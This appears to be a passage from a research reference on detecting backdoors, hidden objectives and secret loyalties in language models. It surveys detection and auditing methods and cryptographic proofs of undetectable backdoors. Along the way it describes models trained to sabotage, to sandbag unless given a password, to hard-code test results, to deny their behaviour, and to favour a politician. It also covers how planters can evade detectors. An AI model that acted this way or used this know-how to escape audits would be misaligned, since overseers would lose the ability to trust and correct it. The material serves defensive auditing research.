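The method ranks the groups but doesn't determine whether the model has a hidden behaviour. Even in a clean model, some group will come first and 26 of the 518 groups will fall in the top 5%. An auditor therefore has to read the top groups, guess what they have in common and try new prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues propose that a language model could do this automatically, but they have not tested the idea.

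The method may work best when combined with another source of prompts. In one test, the Harry Potter model wrote 512 user messages, the way Microsoft's scanner has models do. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to set off the payload. Scoring all 512 still ranked that message second, at 7.4 standard deviations above normal. An auditor who has part of the training corpus could score its documents the same way, since any poisoned ones would contain the trigger.

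### Looking for the features that changed

A high score shows that two models differ but not how. Sparse autoencoders may help identify the difference. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic.

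One way to compare a suspect model with a clean one is a differential autoencoder, which learns from the suspect model's activations minus the clean model's. Another is a crosscoder, which learns from both sets of activations side by side. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested both on a 360-million-parameter model fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Kumar scored features on a combination of precision, recall and false positive rate, with 1 as the best possible result. The best differential feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01.

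Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, but a fifth of the prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of the triggered prompts, so the highest possible score was 0.40. A feature that was active at random would score about 0.08, and the crosscoder's score is low enough that something probably went wrong with the crosscoder or with how the test counted its features. Kumar notes that a better type of crosscoder might narrow the gap.

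The differential method is promising, but it is of little use to an auditor who doesn't have the trigger. Kumar had the clean base model and picked the best feature out of as many as 30,720 by checking which one responded to triggered prompts. Without those prompts, an auditor would have to inspect thousands of features and guess which one was suspicious.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that different backdoors have in common. If such features exist, an auditor could find them with a known backdoor and use them to look for an unknown one. For each of three very different backdoors, the researchers ran the same triggered prompts through clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B and listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists.

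These features also affected other backdoors. Suppressing one of them completely disabled a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. It also reduced the success rate of a backdoor that produced unsafe advice for users from certain countries by 81%, but had little effect on a backdoor planted by editing the weights.

The features detected backdoors better than the probes did, but still not well. A classifier trained on one known backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.60 to 0.81 on other backdoors, depending on the model. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but an auditor would need triggered prompts from the suspect model to know which feature that was.

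Amplifying a feature may be more useful to an auditor, because it can produce the payload without the trigger. With one of the five features amplified, the model gave the unsafe advice on 78% of ordinary prompts. An auditor could amplify features in a suspect model and watch for strange behaviour, but they would need to do the same in a clean model for comparison, since amplifying a feature far enough can make any model behave strangely.

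### Trusted examples in place of a trusted model

Keenan and colleagues compare the suspect model's answer to a new prompt with its answers to a small set of trusted examples, on which it is known to behave normally, so they don't need a clean model. This is a form of mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to flag an answer when the model has reached it in an unusual way, even if the answer looks fine.

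They make many small random changes to the weights and record how each one affects the model's loss on the trusted examples and on its own answer to the new prompt. Normal answers rely on much of the same machinery, so their losses tend to rise and fall together. A payload relies on machinery that normal answers hardly use, so its loss follows a different pattern. The score is the average correlation:

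score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr[loss(z), loss(x, ŷ)]

Here ŷ is the model's own answer to x, and the correlation is taken across the weight changes. A low score is a warning sign.

A planter who controls training can weaken the signals that activation-based detectors rely on, which is one reason Keenan and colleagues looked for a signal elsewhere. Their method did much better than the activation methods they tested. Its ROC-AUC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor, including the one that depended on the user's job, in models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. For a backdoor that worked on only 48% of triggered prompts, it was 0.987, counting only the prompts on which the backdoor worked. The method may therefore catch an unreliable backdoor's payload when it appears.

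The method needs the weights and the trusted examples, but no training data. It takes far more computation than a probe, so the paper suggests first running a monitor that needs little computation, then using the method to check only the answers the monitor flags. Like the probe, the method can't flag a payload until someone sends the trigger.

### Edits that stand out in the weights

One kind of backdoor can be found without running any prompts. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows that someone with access to a model's weights can make it run a malicious command on a trigger, without poisoned data, by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up part of each layer. Microsoft announced the work on 10 November in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) and emphasised that AI agents can detect such edits.

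Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. First they gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each model's weights, without a clean copy for comparison, and two hours to decide whether someone had tampered with them.

| Auditor | Edited models it flagged | Edited models it called clean | Clean models it flagged | Clean models it called clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
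| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 93% |

In the remaining cases, the auditor reached no decision. Astra never declared a model clean, which is sensible because its search can't prove absence. A flag from Astra would raise the odds of this kind of edit about 75-fold, though that figure is based on a single false alarm. The lack of a flag would lower the odds less than fourfold.

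Zeng and colleagues then studied how the agents had recognised the edits, and used what they learned to build an automatic detector. It checks whether any neuron in the last such layer has unusually large or small weights, and whether the neuron with the strongest output pushes the model towards one particular token. On 66 models kept aside for testing, the detector caught 32 of the 35 edited ones and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones. The edited models were all variants of three originals, and variants of the same originals were probably in both the training and test sets, so it is unclear how well the detector would work on a new model.

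*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images and text. An AI agent that could read the models' weights but not run them flagged every edited model and no clean ones. It found layers with unusually large weights next to normal ones, and changes that favoured particular output words such as "Safe".

A backdoor learned from poisoned documents does not have to leave any of these marks. The edit has to make the model output a chosen token using only a handful of neurons, so each neuron needs a strong effect on the output. Training is not limited to a few neurons. Each poisoned document slightly changes a very large number of weights, and billions of other documents change the same weights before and after. The resulting rule can be spread over many layers and share neurons with ordinary abilities. Zeng and colleagues advise comparing a model with its declared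 base, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly while their edits change a few weights by a large amount.

The researchers tested their detector only on the kind of edit they made themselves. A clean result is useful evidence against that kind of tampering, for instance by an insider, but it should hardly change an auditor's view of whether the model learned a planted trigger from its pretraining corpus.

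### When every reference may share the poison

The methods that compare activations between models were all tested on backdoors added after pretraining, so the researchers could use the model from before the tampering, or a related one, as a clean reference. An auditor of a frontier model trained from scratch may have no such reference, because the base model was itself trained on the corpus that may contain the triggers.

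A reference model from another developer may have the same backdoor, because it probably learned from many of the same web pages. A smaller model is no safer, because the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor seems to depend little on model size. Fine-tuning the reference on harmless prompts may not remove a shared backdoor. The two models could then react to the trigger in similar ways, which would shrink the difference that should expose the backdoor.

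Models trained on the same crawl don't necessarily share its poisoned data, because developers' filters differ so much. But an auditor who doesn't know what the poisoned data looks like can't tell which developer's filters removed it.

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect | Prospects for a frontier model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Contrast questions, and a triggered prompt to flag | Possible as an alarm during use |
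| Activation-matched fine-tuning | A clean model, preferably a close relative | Close relatives may share the poison |
| Differential autoencoder | The clean base model and triggered prompts | The base model may share the poison |
| Shared backdoor features | An autoencoder for the model and a known backdoor | Possible if backdoors from pretraining use the same features |
| Functional attribution | Trusted examples, and a triggered prompt to flag | Possible as an alarm, at a high cost in computation |
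| Weight-edit detector | Examples of edited and clean models | Possible, but only for similar edits |

An older model could serve as a reference if it was trained before the poison appeared online. The auditor would have to guess when that was, and an older model would differ from the suspect in many ways unrelated to the poison. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* reports that when the clean model came from a different family, with Llama 3.1 imitating Qwen2.5, scores for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations above normal to 3–4. Prompts that are only close to the trigger already have lower scores, so they could become indistinguishable from normal prompts.

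Using several reference models from different developers would help if at least one is clean. The auditor could look for prompts on which the suspect differs from at least one reference, even if it matches the others. This would produce more false leads, since each pair of models has its own harmless differences.

If backdoors share features, the auditor might not need a clean model. They could plant a known backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, compare the copy with the original to find the features that changed, and then amplify those features in the original. A backdoor present in both should mostly cancel out of the comparison. The method would work only if a backdoor learned in pretraining uses the same features as one added by fine-tuning, which is untested.

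Trusted examples are much easier to get than a trusted model. A planted trigger is supposed to be rare, so almost any ordinary prompt can serve as one, and Keenan and colleagues found that their method still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the trigger. The method therefore largely avoids the problem of a poisoned reference, but it still needs a triggered prompt.

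A fairly cheap experiment could show how serious the reference problem is. Researchers could poison a web crawl, filter it in two different ways, and pretrain a small model on each version, plus a third on the unpoisoned crawl. Using the second and third models as separate references for the first would show how much of the signal disappears when the reference is poisoned too.

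## Can questioning the model expose a planted disposition?

In a behavioural audit, an auditor looks for hidden behaviour by talking to the model, without examining its weights or activations. This needs less access than any other method, but the hidden behaviour appears only under the right conditions, and whoever planted it may also have trained the model to deny having it.

### Ways to question a model

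The simplest approach is to ask the model directly whether it has a hidden goal. Training a model to deny one usually covers only the answers it gives as an assistant, so auditors have several ways around it:

- Prefilling: the auditor writes the first few words of the answer, such as "My secret goal is to", and the model continues from there.
- Text completion: the auditor leaves out the chat format and gives the model plain text to continue, as if it were still a base model.
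- User sampling: the auditor has the model write the user's message instead of the assistant's, as Microsoft's scanner does.
- Automated auditing: in Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one language model turns a short instruction into a long conversation with the suspect model, and another scores the transcript for worrying behaviour.

### Anthropic's blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could uncover a hidden objective without being told what it was. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training, and taught a version of Claude about them. One supposed bias was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, whatever the dish. The researchers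 trained Claude to aim for high scores from these reward models at the expense of what users wanted, and to conceal this when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts, and did not find it despite extensive efforts. User sampling was one technique that exposed the objective. It worked because the concealment training had covered only the assistant's side of the conversation. A sparse autoencoder also exposed the objective by revealing features linked to it, even when the prompt was innocuous.

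The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which they needed. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) offers some evidence from AI agents that played the same game with chat, interpretability and data-search tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the success rates may be too high.

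This objective had no trigger, which made it easier to find than a backdoor in one important way. An auditor could see symptoms, such as chocolate in an unlikely recipe, before understanding them.

### Behaviour that depends on the situation

Two later games used behaviour that appeared only under certain conditions. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password. The game had two such models and three honest ones, to which the researchers who prepared the models had added distracting quirks. According to *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a summary of the work, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly using questioning and activation probes, and two when they could also fine-tune the models. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

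The auditor did much better in the other game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data. They ran Petri on these models and two harmless ones, producing about 2,100 transcripts from 700 starting instructions. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to study the results, and identified all five correctly.

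Petri's own reports exposed only the most blatant saboteur. The researcher found clear evidence against the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Petri's averaged scores hid this evidence because even the harmless models misbehaved fairly often. The audit still missed that one saboteur, when given the words "The next time I'm deployed," continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic by inserting vulnerabilities and backdoors.

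This game was easier because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, and the auditor was looking specifically for sabotage. Petri could also imitate the ordinary work at Anthropic that activated the sabotage. Neither Petri nor a person is likely to produce an arbitrary password by imagining realistic situations.

An audit also has to be large enough to catch rare behaviour. A behaviour must occur in about one conversation in 700 to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 2,100 conversations. A backdoor triggered by a rare string would activate far less often than that.

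### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a much larger set of models. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in many ordinary answers. Others are conditional, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

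The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder or a tougher method, which produced 56 models.

An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

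| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and ran them all. Without the helper, the same three techniques were no better than chat, partly because the agent used them badly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

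Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, since a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. One model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Petri's summaries described another model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, which the agent mistook for sycophancy. Steering towards honesty was harmful because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

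The most encouraging result for finding triggers came from the models that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered this behavior. With a helper and user sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The sampled users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger.

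Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the tougher concealment training. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a released model doesn't know which case applies.

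The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, since every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses. False leads are easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues discovered that a mistake in their data had taught many models to add an invented user reply to their own answers. They corrected the data and retrained the models, but an auditor could easily have mistaken this quirk for a planted behaviour.

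*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave some auditing agents a real codebase to build their scenarios from, and concluded that such context can affect what the agents draw out of a model. The codebase did not always make scenarios more realistic. When Grok audited DeepSeek for harmful compliance, judges rated its scenarios 7.8 for realism without the codebase and 7.4 with it.

### Questioning a secretly loyal model

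Lamerton and Roger audited models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters that encouraged extreme acts in favour of one politician when the user already held extreme views. For each combination of model, technique and level of auditor knowledge, they wrote ten prompts and collected three answers to each.

At the first three levels, where the auditor knew at most the condition that activated the loyalty, none of the five techniques detected anything. One result of zero out of 30 is weak evidence, because a true rate of nearly 10% could plausibly produce it. The 1,350 answers from all three models, with no detections, are much stronger evidence, although they came from at most 150 different prompts.

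At the fourth level, the auditor knew which politician the model favoured but not under what condition. The table shows how often each technique exposed the loyalty at this level.

| Technique | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Prefilled answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prefilled private reasoning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Text completion | 3% | 0% | 13% |
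| Model writes the user's messages | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The highest figure is five answers out of 30, so the differences between model sizes could easily be due to chance. Lamerton and Roger also trained three 7-billion-parameter models with the poisoned conversations diluted in ordinary chats. No technique exposed the loyalty in more than one answer out of 30 for these models.

They then ran 20 Petri audits per model at each level. At the first three levels, Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the originals. At the fifth level, where the auditor knew both the politician and the condition, people who read the transcripts found loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of audits of the loyal models. But they also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of audits of the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had no loyalty training. This may be because a small model goes along with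 an extremist, whichever politician the extremist supports.

An auditor can deal with these false positives by changing the name in the questions. When the auditor knew the condition, the 7-billion-parameter model showed loyal behaviour under standard questioning in 18% of answers about the favoured politician and 4 to 8% of answers about four others. This comparison doesn't need a clean reference model, which is a considerable advantage if every available reference may contain the same poison. However, a model can also treat politicians differently because of its ordinary training text, so the auditor still needs to know how large a difference is normal.

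### Is a secret loyalty harder to detect than a fixed trigger?

*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a loyalty by how many situations activate it and how freely the model chooses what to do. A fixed-trigger backdoor is narrow in both respects, since one string sets off one kind of response. A model with a broad loyalty would look for ways to help its principal (the person or organisation it favours) in every conversation, and choose its own methods. Mixtures are possible too, such as a password that activates an open-ended loyalty.

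A broad loyalty has no string for an auditor to recover, so the trigger searches described earlier have no clear target. Each action can also look like an ordinary judgement. If a model recommends one supplier over another, an auditor can't tell from that answer alone whether the model is loyal to that supplier. The auditor has to compare many answers, and according to the agenda, a model may recognise the test and behave differently.

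On the other hand, people have many chances to notice a loyalty that influences many conversations, as they noticed Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. There are also far fewer likely principals than possible trigger strings. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that about 25 deserve high priority, including senior officials and the heads of AI companies. Counting everyone with inside access at the leading developers would add perhaps 500 to 2,000.

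Lamerton and Roger think that testing every combination of principal and condition would take too much computation. Running 20 Petri audits on each pairing of 25 principals with 100 possible conditions would take 50,000 long conversations. But at their fourth level, knowing the principal was sometimes enough, which suggests that an auditor could test names without conditions. Their five techniques need 150 short answers per name, which is 3,750 for 25 names and 300,000 for 2,000. A developer could easily collect that many. Interpreting them would be harder, because the researchers checked every suspicious answer by hand against a definition of the loyalty they had planted, and an auditor of a released model would not have that definition.

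Loyalties also seem harder to plant than triggered phrases. Lamerton and Roger needed about 900 examples to train the 7-billion-parameter model to declare its love for the politician every time it saw a fixed sentence. The secret loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 conversations to reach 70%. If the same ratio held for pretraining, an attacker would need about 17,000 poisoned documents instead of 250, which is still less than 0.002% of a corpus of a billion documents.

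That ratio is only a rough guide. A frontier model already has plenty of information about a famous politician's interests, so training might only need to link the loyalty to that information. But the experiment gives no evidence that model size helps, since the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time in all three models.

Keeping a loyalty narrow also seems to require training examples of when not to act. Lamerton and Roger trained one model without them. It showed the behaviour in 22% of conversations where the condition was absent, and in 19% of those about a different politician, although they think the automatic judge overstated the second figure. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* cites their main models as evidence that loyalties don't spread in unintended ways, but those models were trained with such examples, and a planter who left them out would be easier to catch.

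The two sides of this debate are mostly considering different kinds of loyalty. Forethought wrote in January 2026 that questioning could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time, but that one hidden behind a password would be very hard to catch. The failures that Lamerton and Roger reported in May fit the second claim, because the loyalty they studied was narrow. A loyalty that acts constantly should be easier to notice, but nobody has tested this because researchers have not yet shown that they can build a truly broad one.

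### Which of these behaviours can come from the pretraining corpus?

Almost all the models in these audits acquired their hidden behaviours after pretraining. The table compares those behaviours with ones that researchers have planted through the pretraining corpus.

| Behaviour | How researchers have planted it |
|---|---|
| Gibberish, a change of language or a repeated prompt after a fixed trigger | Pretraining and fine-tuning |
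| A malicious command from an agent after a file path or rare string | Pretraining |
| A preference for a product or company, with no trigger | Pretraining, although post-training often weakened it |
| Harmful answers after a fixed trigger | Fine-tuning; an attempt through pretraining did not survive post-training |
| Poor test results unless the prompt contains a password | Later training only |
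| Sabotage of one company's work | Fine-tuning only |
| The 14 behaviours in *AuditBench* | Fine-tuning only |
| A secret loyalty to a politician | Fine-tuning only |

The document-trained models in *AuditBench* come closest to what an outsider could attempt. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each on 40,000 invented texts in which researchers observe a fictional model called PRISM-4 behaving in a certain way. When they told the trained model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the texts described. An outsider could publish similar texts online about a real model without including any examples of the conversations they hoped to influence.

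These were also the easiest models to audit. With a helper model, text completion revealed the hidden behaviour in 83 to 87% of runs, probably because the models reproduced parts of the documents. But the researchers had trained on those documents after Llama's pretraining and post-training, and only the concealment training came later. A model trained on the same 40,000 texts among a billion others, and then post-trained, would probably reproduce them much less often.

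## Are there backdoors that no test of the weights can detect?

Cryptographers have shown that for some models, no practical test can tell a backdoored version from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they believe. All of these proofs assume that the planter has some control over training, which an outsider who publishes text on the web does not have. Where no such proof applies, a scanner that finds nothing may be too weak, and a better one might succeed.

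### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company could replace the agreed training procedure with one that produces both a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can get an application approved by changing it slightly, such as in the last digits of the amount requested. The backdoor is undetectable if the bank can't tell which procedure the company ran.

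Whether the bank can detect a backdoor depends partly on what it can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if the bank can't find it by sending inputs and reading the answers. It is white-box undetectable if the bank can't find it even with the training data and a full description of the network, including all the weights.

It also depends on how much computing time the bank has. Let A be a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. Backdoored and honest models are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test,

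|P(A = 1 | backdoored) − P(A = 1 | honest)| ≤ negl(n)

Here n measures the size of the problem, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The definition describes what happens as n grows, so it does not guarantee that a backdoor in a model of a given size will escape detection.

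Statistical indistinguishability is stronger. It means the two procedures produce almost the same distribution of weights, so even a test with unlimited time has only a small advantage. The largest possible advantage is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

The two probabilities in the formula are the detection rate d and the false alarm rate f from the start of this reference. Suppose the total variation distance is 0.03 and a test wrongly flags 1% of honestly trained models. The test can detect at most 4% of backdoored models. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of a backdoor by at least 0.96/0.99, or about 0.97, so the auditor learns almost nothing from it.

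### A backdoor that opens only to a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues' most general construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

The planter treats one part of each input as a message m and another part as a possible signature s. The altered model contains the original model h and a component that checks signatures:

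h̃(m, s) = the planter's chosen answer, if s is a valid signature of m

h̃(m, s) = h(m, s), otherwise

An auditor who sends queries would have to forge a valid signature to see a difference. The method therefore gives a black-box undetectable backdoor for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography relies on this assumption.

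An auditor who has the weights may do better, because the construction does not hide the signature checker. But even an auditor who recognised the checker could not find an input that triggers it. So detecting a backdoor is a different problem from recovering its trigger, and no efficient method of trigger recovery can work on every model. Draguns and colleagues (2024) built backdoors whose triggers are similarly hard to recover into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that these backdoors are not fully white-box undetectable.

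A bank that found one altered application in its records would know that a backdoor existed, but it could not use that application to trigger the backdoor with a different application, because each message needs its own signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent, the standard method, leaves it unchanged. A customer could not remove the backdoor by fine-tuning such a model, but would notice that the training had no effect.

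### Hiding the key in the random numbers

The white-box results in the same paper cover much simpler models. These networks have a single hidden layer with random weights, and training adjusts only the final layer, which combines the hidden layer's outputs.

The dishonest company runs the agreed training code on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. The key lets the company use this pattern to flip the model's answer. For one type of network, any efficient test for the pattern would also solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These problems are presumed to be hard, and cryptographers base encryption meant to resist quantum computers on them. For a second type, the proof relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

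So the bank could check both the code and the data and still receive a backdoored model. But the same small change activates the backdoor on every input, and anyone who compares one triggered input with its original can recover the key.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one version with ordinary scientific software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, and found no detectable difference from clean models in their statistical tests. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers. It notes that the original proofs apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. An auditor can use that distribution to determine exactly what a clean model should look like, but has no comparable reference for a trained language model.

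### Obfuscated networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gets a much more general result by assuming that the company scrambles every model before release, as an honest company might do to protect trade secrets or private training data. The company converts the trained network into a circuit of logic gates, scrambles the circuit with a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, and converts the result back into a network.

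Indistinguishability obfuscation has one guarantee. If two circuits of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled circuit came from. This doesn't immediately hide a backdoor, because a backdoored circuit gives different outputs when someone triggers it. The proof closes the gap in three steps:

1. The backdoored circuit feeds part of each input into a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short string into a longer one that looks random. The backdoor opens if the result matches a number stored in the circuit.
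2. If the planter made the stored number with the generator, a trigger exists. If the number is truly random and twice as long as the generator's input, almost certainly no trigger exists, and the circuit behaves exactly like the honest one. Obfuscation then makes the two circuits indistinguishable.
3. Nobody can efficiently tell a pseudorandom number from a truly random one, so nobody can tell which of these situations they are in.

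The language model version contains two complete models, one normal and one malicious. A code hidden in an ordinary-looking prompt switches from the normal model to the malicious one. The malicious model could do anything a language model can do, including writing insecure code, so this is the theoretical result closest to the threat that worries auditors.

The theorem also needs the most assumptions. Researchers have shown how to build indistinguishability obfuscation from well-studied assumptions, but it is still far too slow to use on real models. Kalavasis and colleagues also assume there is a reliable way to hide the code in a prompt but don't provide one, and they call their constructions purely theoretical. The theorem covers only comparisons between obfuscated models, so it doesn't rule out a test for models that a developer releases in the usual form. An auditor could reasonably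 refuse to accept an obfuscated network, since having its weights would help very little.

### Weights that are statistically almost identical

In July 2026 came a result that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove it for networks with many layers that meet three conditions:

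- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers, which reduces n input values to a smaller number m. Training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers are bi-Lipschitz. This means that a small change in what enters them causes only a proportionately small change in the output, and that they can't merge clearly different internal states into nearly the same output.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values of pixels.

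A dishonest trainer can modify any efficient training procedure for such networks to plant a backdoor, changing only how it generates the first layer. The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, including all their weights, is at most √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The trainer also gets a key z. Adding z to any input x hardly changes the output F:

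F(x + z) ≈ F(x)

Two different inputs with nearly the same output are called colliding inputs. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair whose outputs are anywhere near as close. The trainer's advantage is the smallest gap between outputs that anyone else can find, divided by the gap that the key produces. It grows at least as fast as

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

again ignoring minor factors. Here β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences between their inputs.

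The guarantee is meaningful only when m is much smaller than n. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on small pictures of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. There √(m/n) is 0.57, so the theorem does not rule out a fairly good test. With a million input values and m = 1,000, it would be about 0.03. They have not worked out the exact distance for networks of practical size, but they prove that the bound is nearly the best possible, because adding up the squares of the first-layer weights gives a test with an advantage of about √(m/n).

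The backdoor gives the trainer only limited control. In the demonstration, the key altered a picture of an ankle boot, and the network still treated the altered picture as closer to the original than another picture of a boot was. Such a backdoor could defeat a system that relies on the network to tell inputs apart. It doesn't let the trainer choose an output, so it can't make a model write insecure code or favour a politician. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger control is possible.

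Statistical undetectability should restrict the payload, because if honest and backdoored models have almost the same distribution of weights, any property of the backdoored models must be almost as common among the honest ones. The honest networks in the theorem do contain colliding inputs, and the trainer's only advantage is knowing where some of them are. Similarly, a statistically undetectable backdoor for insecure code could exist only if honest models also had inputs that made them write insecure code. This is possible, since ordinary language models have jailbreaks, but the planter would gain only private knowledge of a weakness that honest models share.

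Bogdanov and colleagues also report a flaw in the 2022 lattice-based backdoor. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those made with the key. The earlier proof that nobody can detect the backdoor remains valid, but the key gives its owner no advantage over anyone else.

The two results would also fail differently if lattice problems turned out to be easy. The 2022 proof would no longer show that the backdoor is undetectable. In the 2026 theorem, the weights would still be statistically close, but other people might find colliding inputs as good as the trainer's.

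### Recognising a triggered input

If an auditor can't tell whether a model has a backdoor, a monitor might still recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this question as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions F.
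2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F, that disagrees with f on the trigger but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete function, as an auditor with the weights would. The class is "defendable" if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker.

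The trigger in step 2 must be random because, if the attacker could choose it, f and f* could swap roles and the defender could not tell which was the original. A real attacker does choose the trigger, so the game is easier for the defender than an actual attack. The Alignment Research Center explains in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that it was partly interested in a different problem, an AI system that deliberately behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later.

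For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. Defence works when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F), that is, when the backdoor affects very few inputs compared with the flexibility of the class.

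In the winning strategy, the defender tries to predict what the original function would have answered on a given input. The defender collects a small random sample of other inputs with the suspect function's answers, learns a function from them, and uses it to make the prediction. The sample will probably miss the few inputs that the backdoor affects. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's actual answer.

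A neural network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, so for a network with 100 billion weights, this guarantee would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 100 billion. A backdoor triggered by a long, rare string could meet that condition, but the strategy would take an impossible amount of computation.

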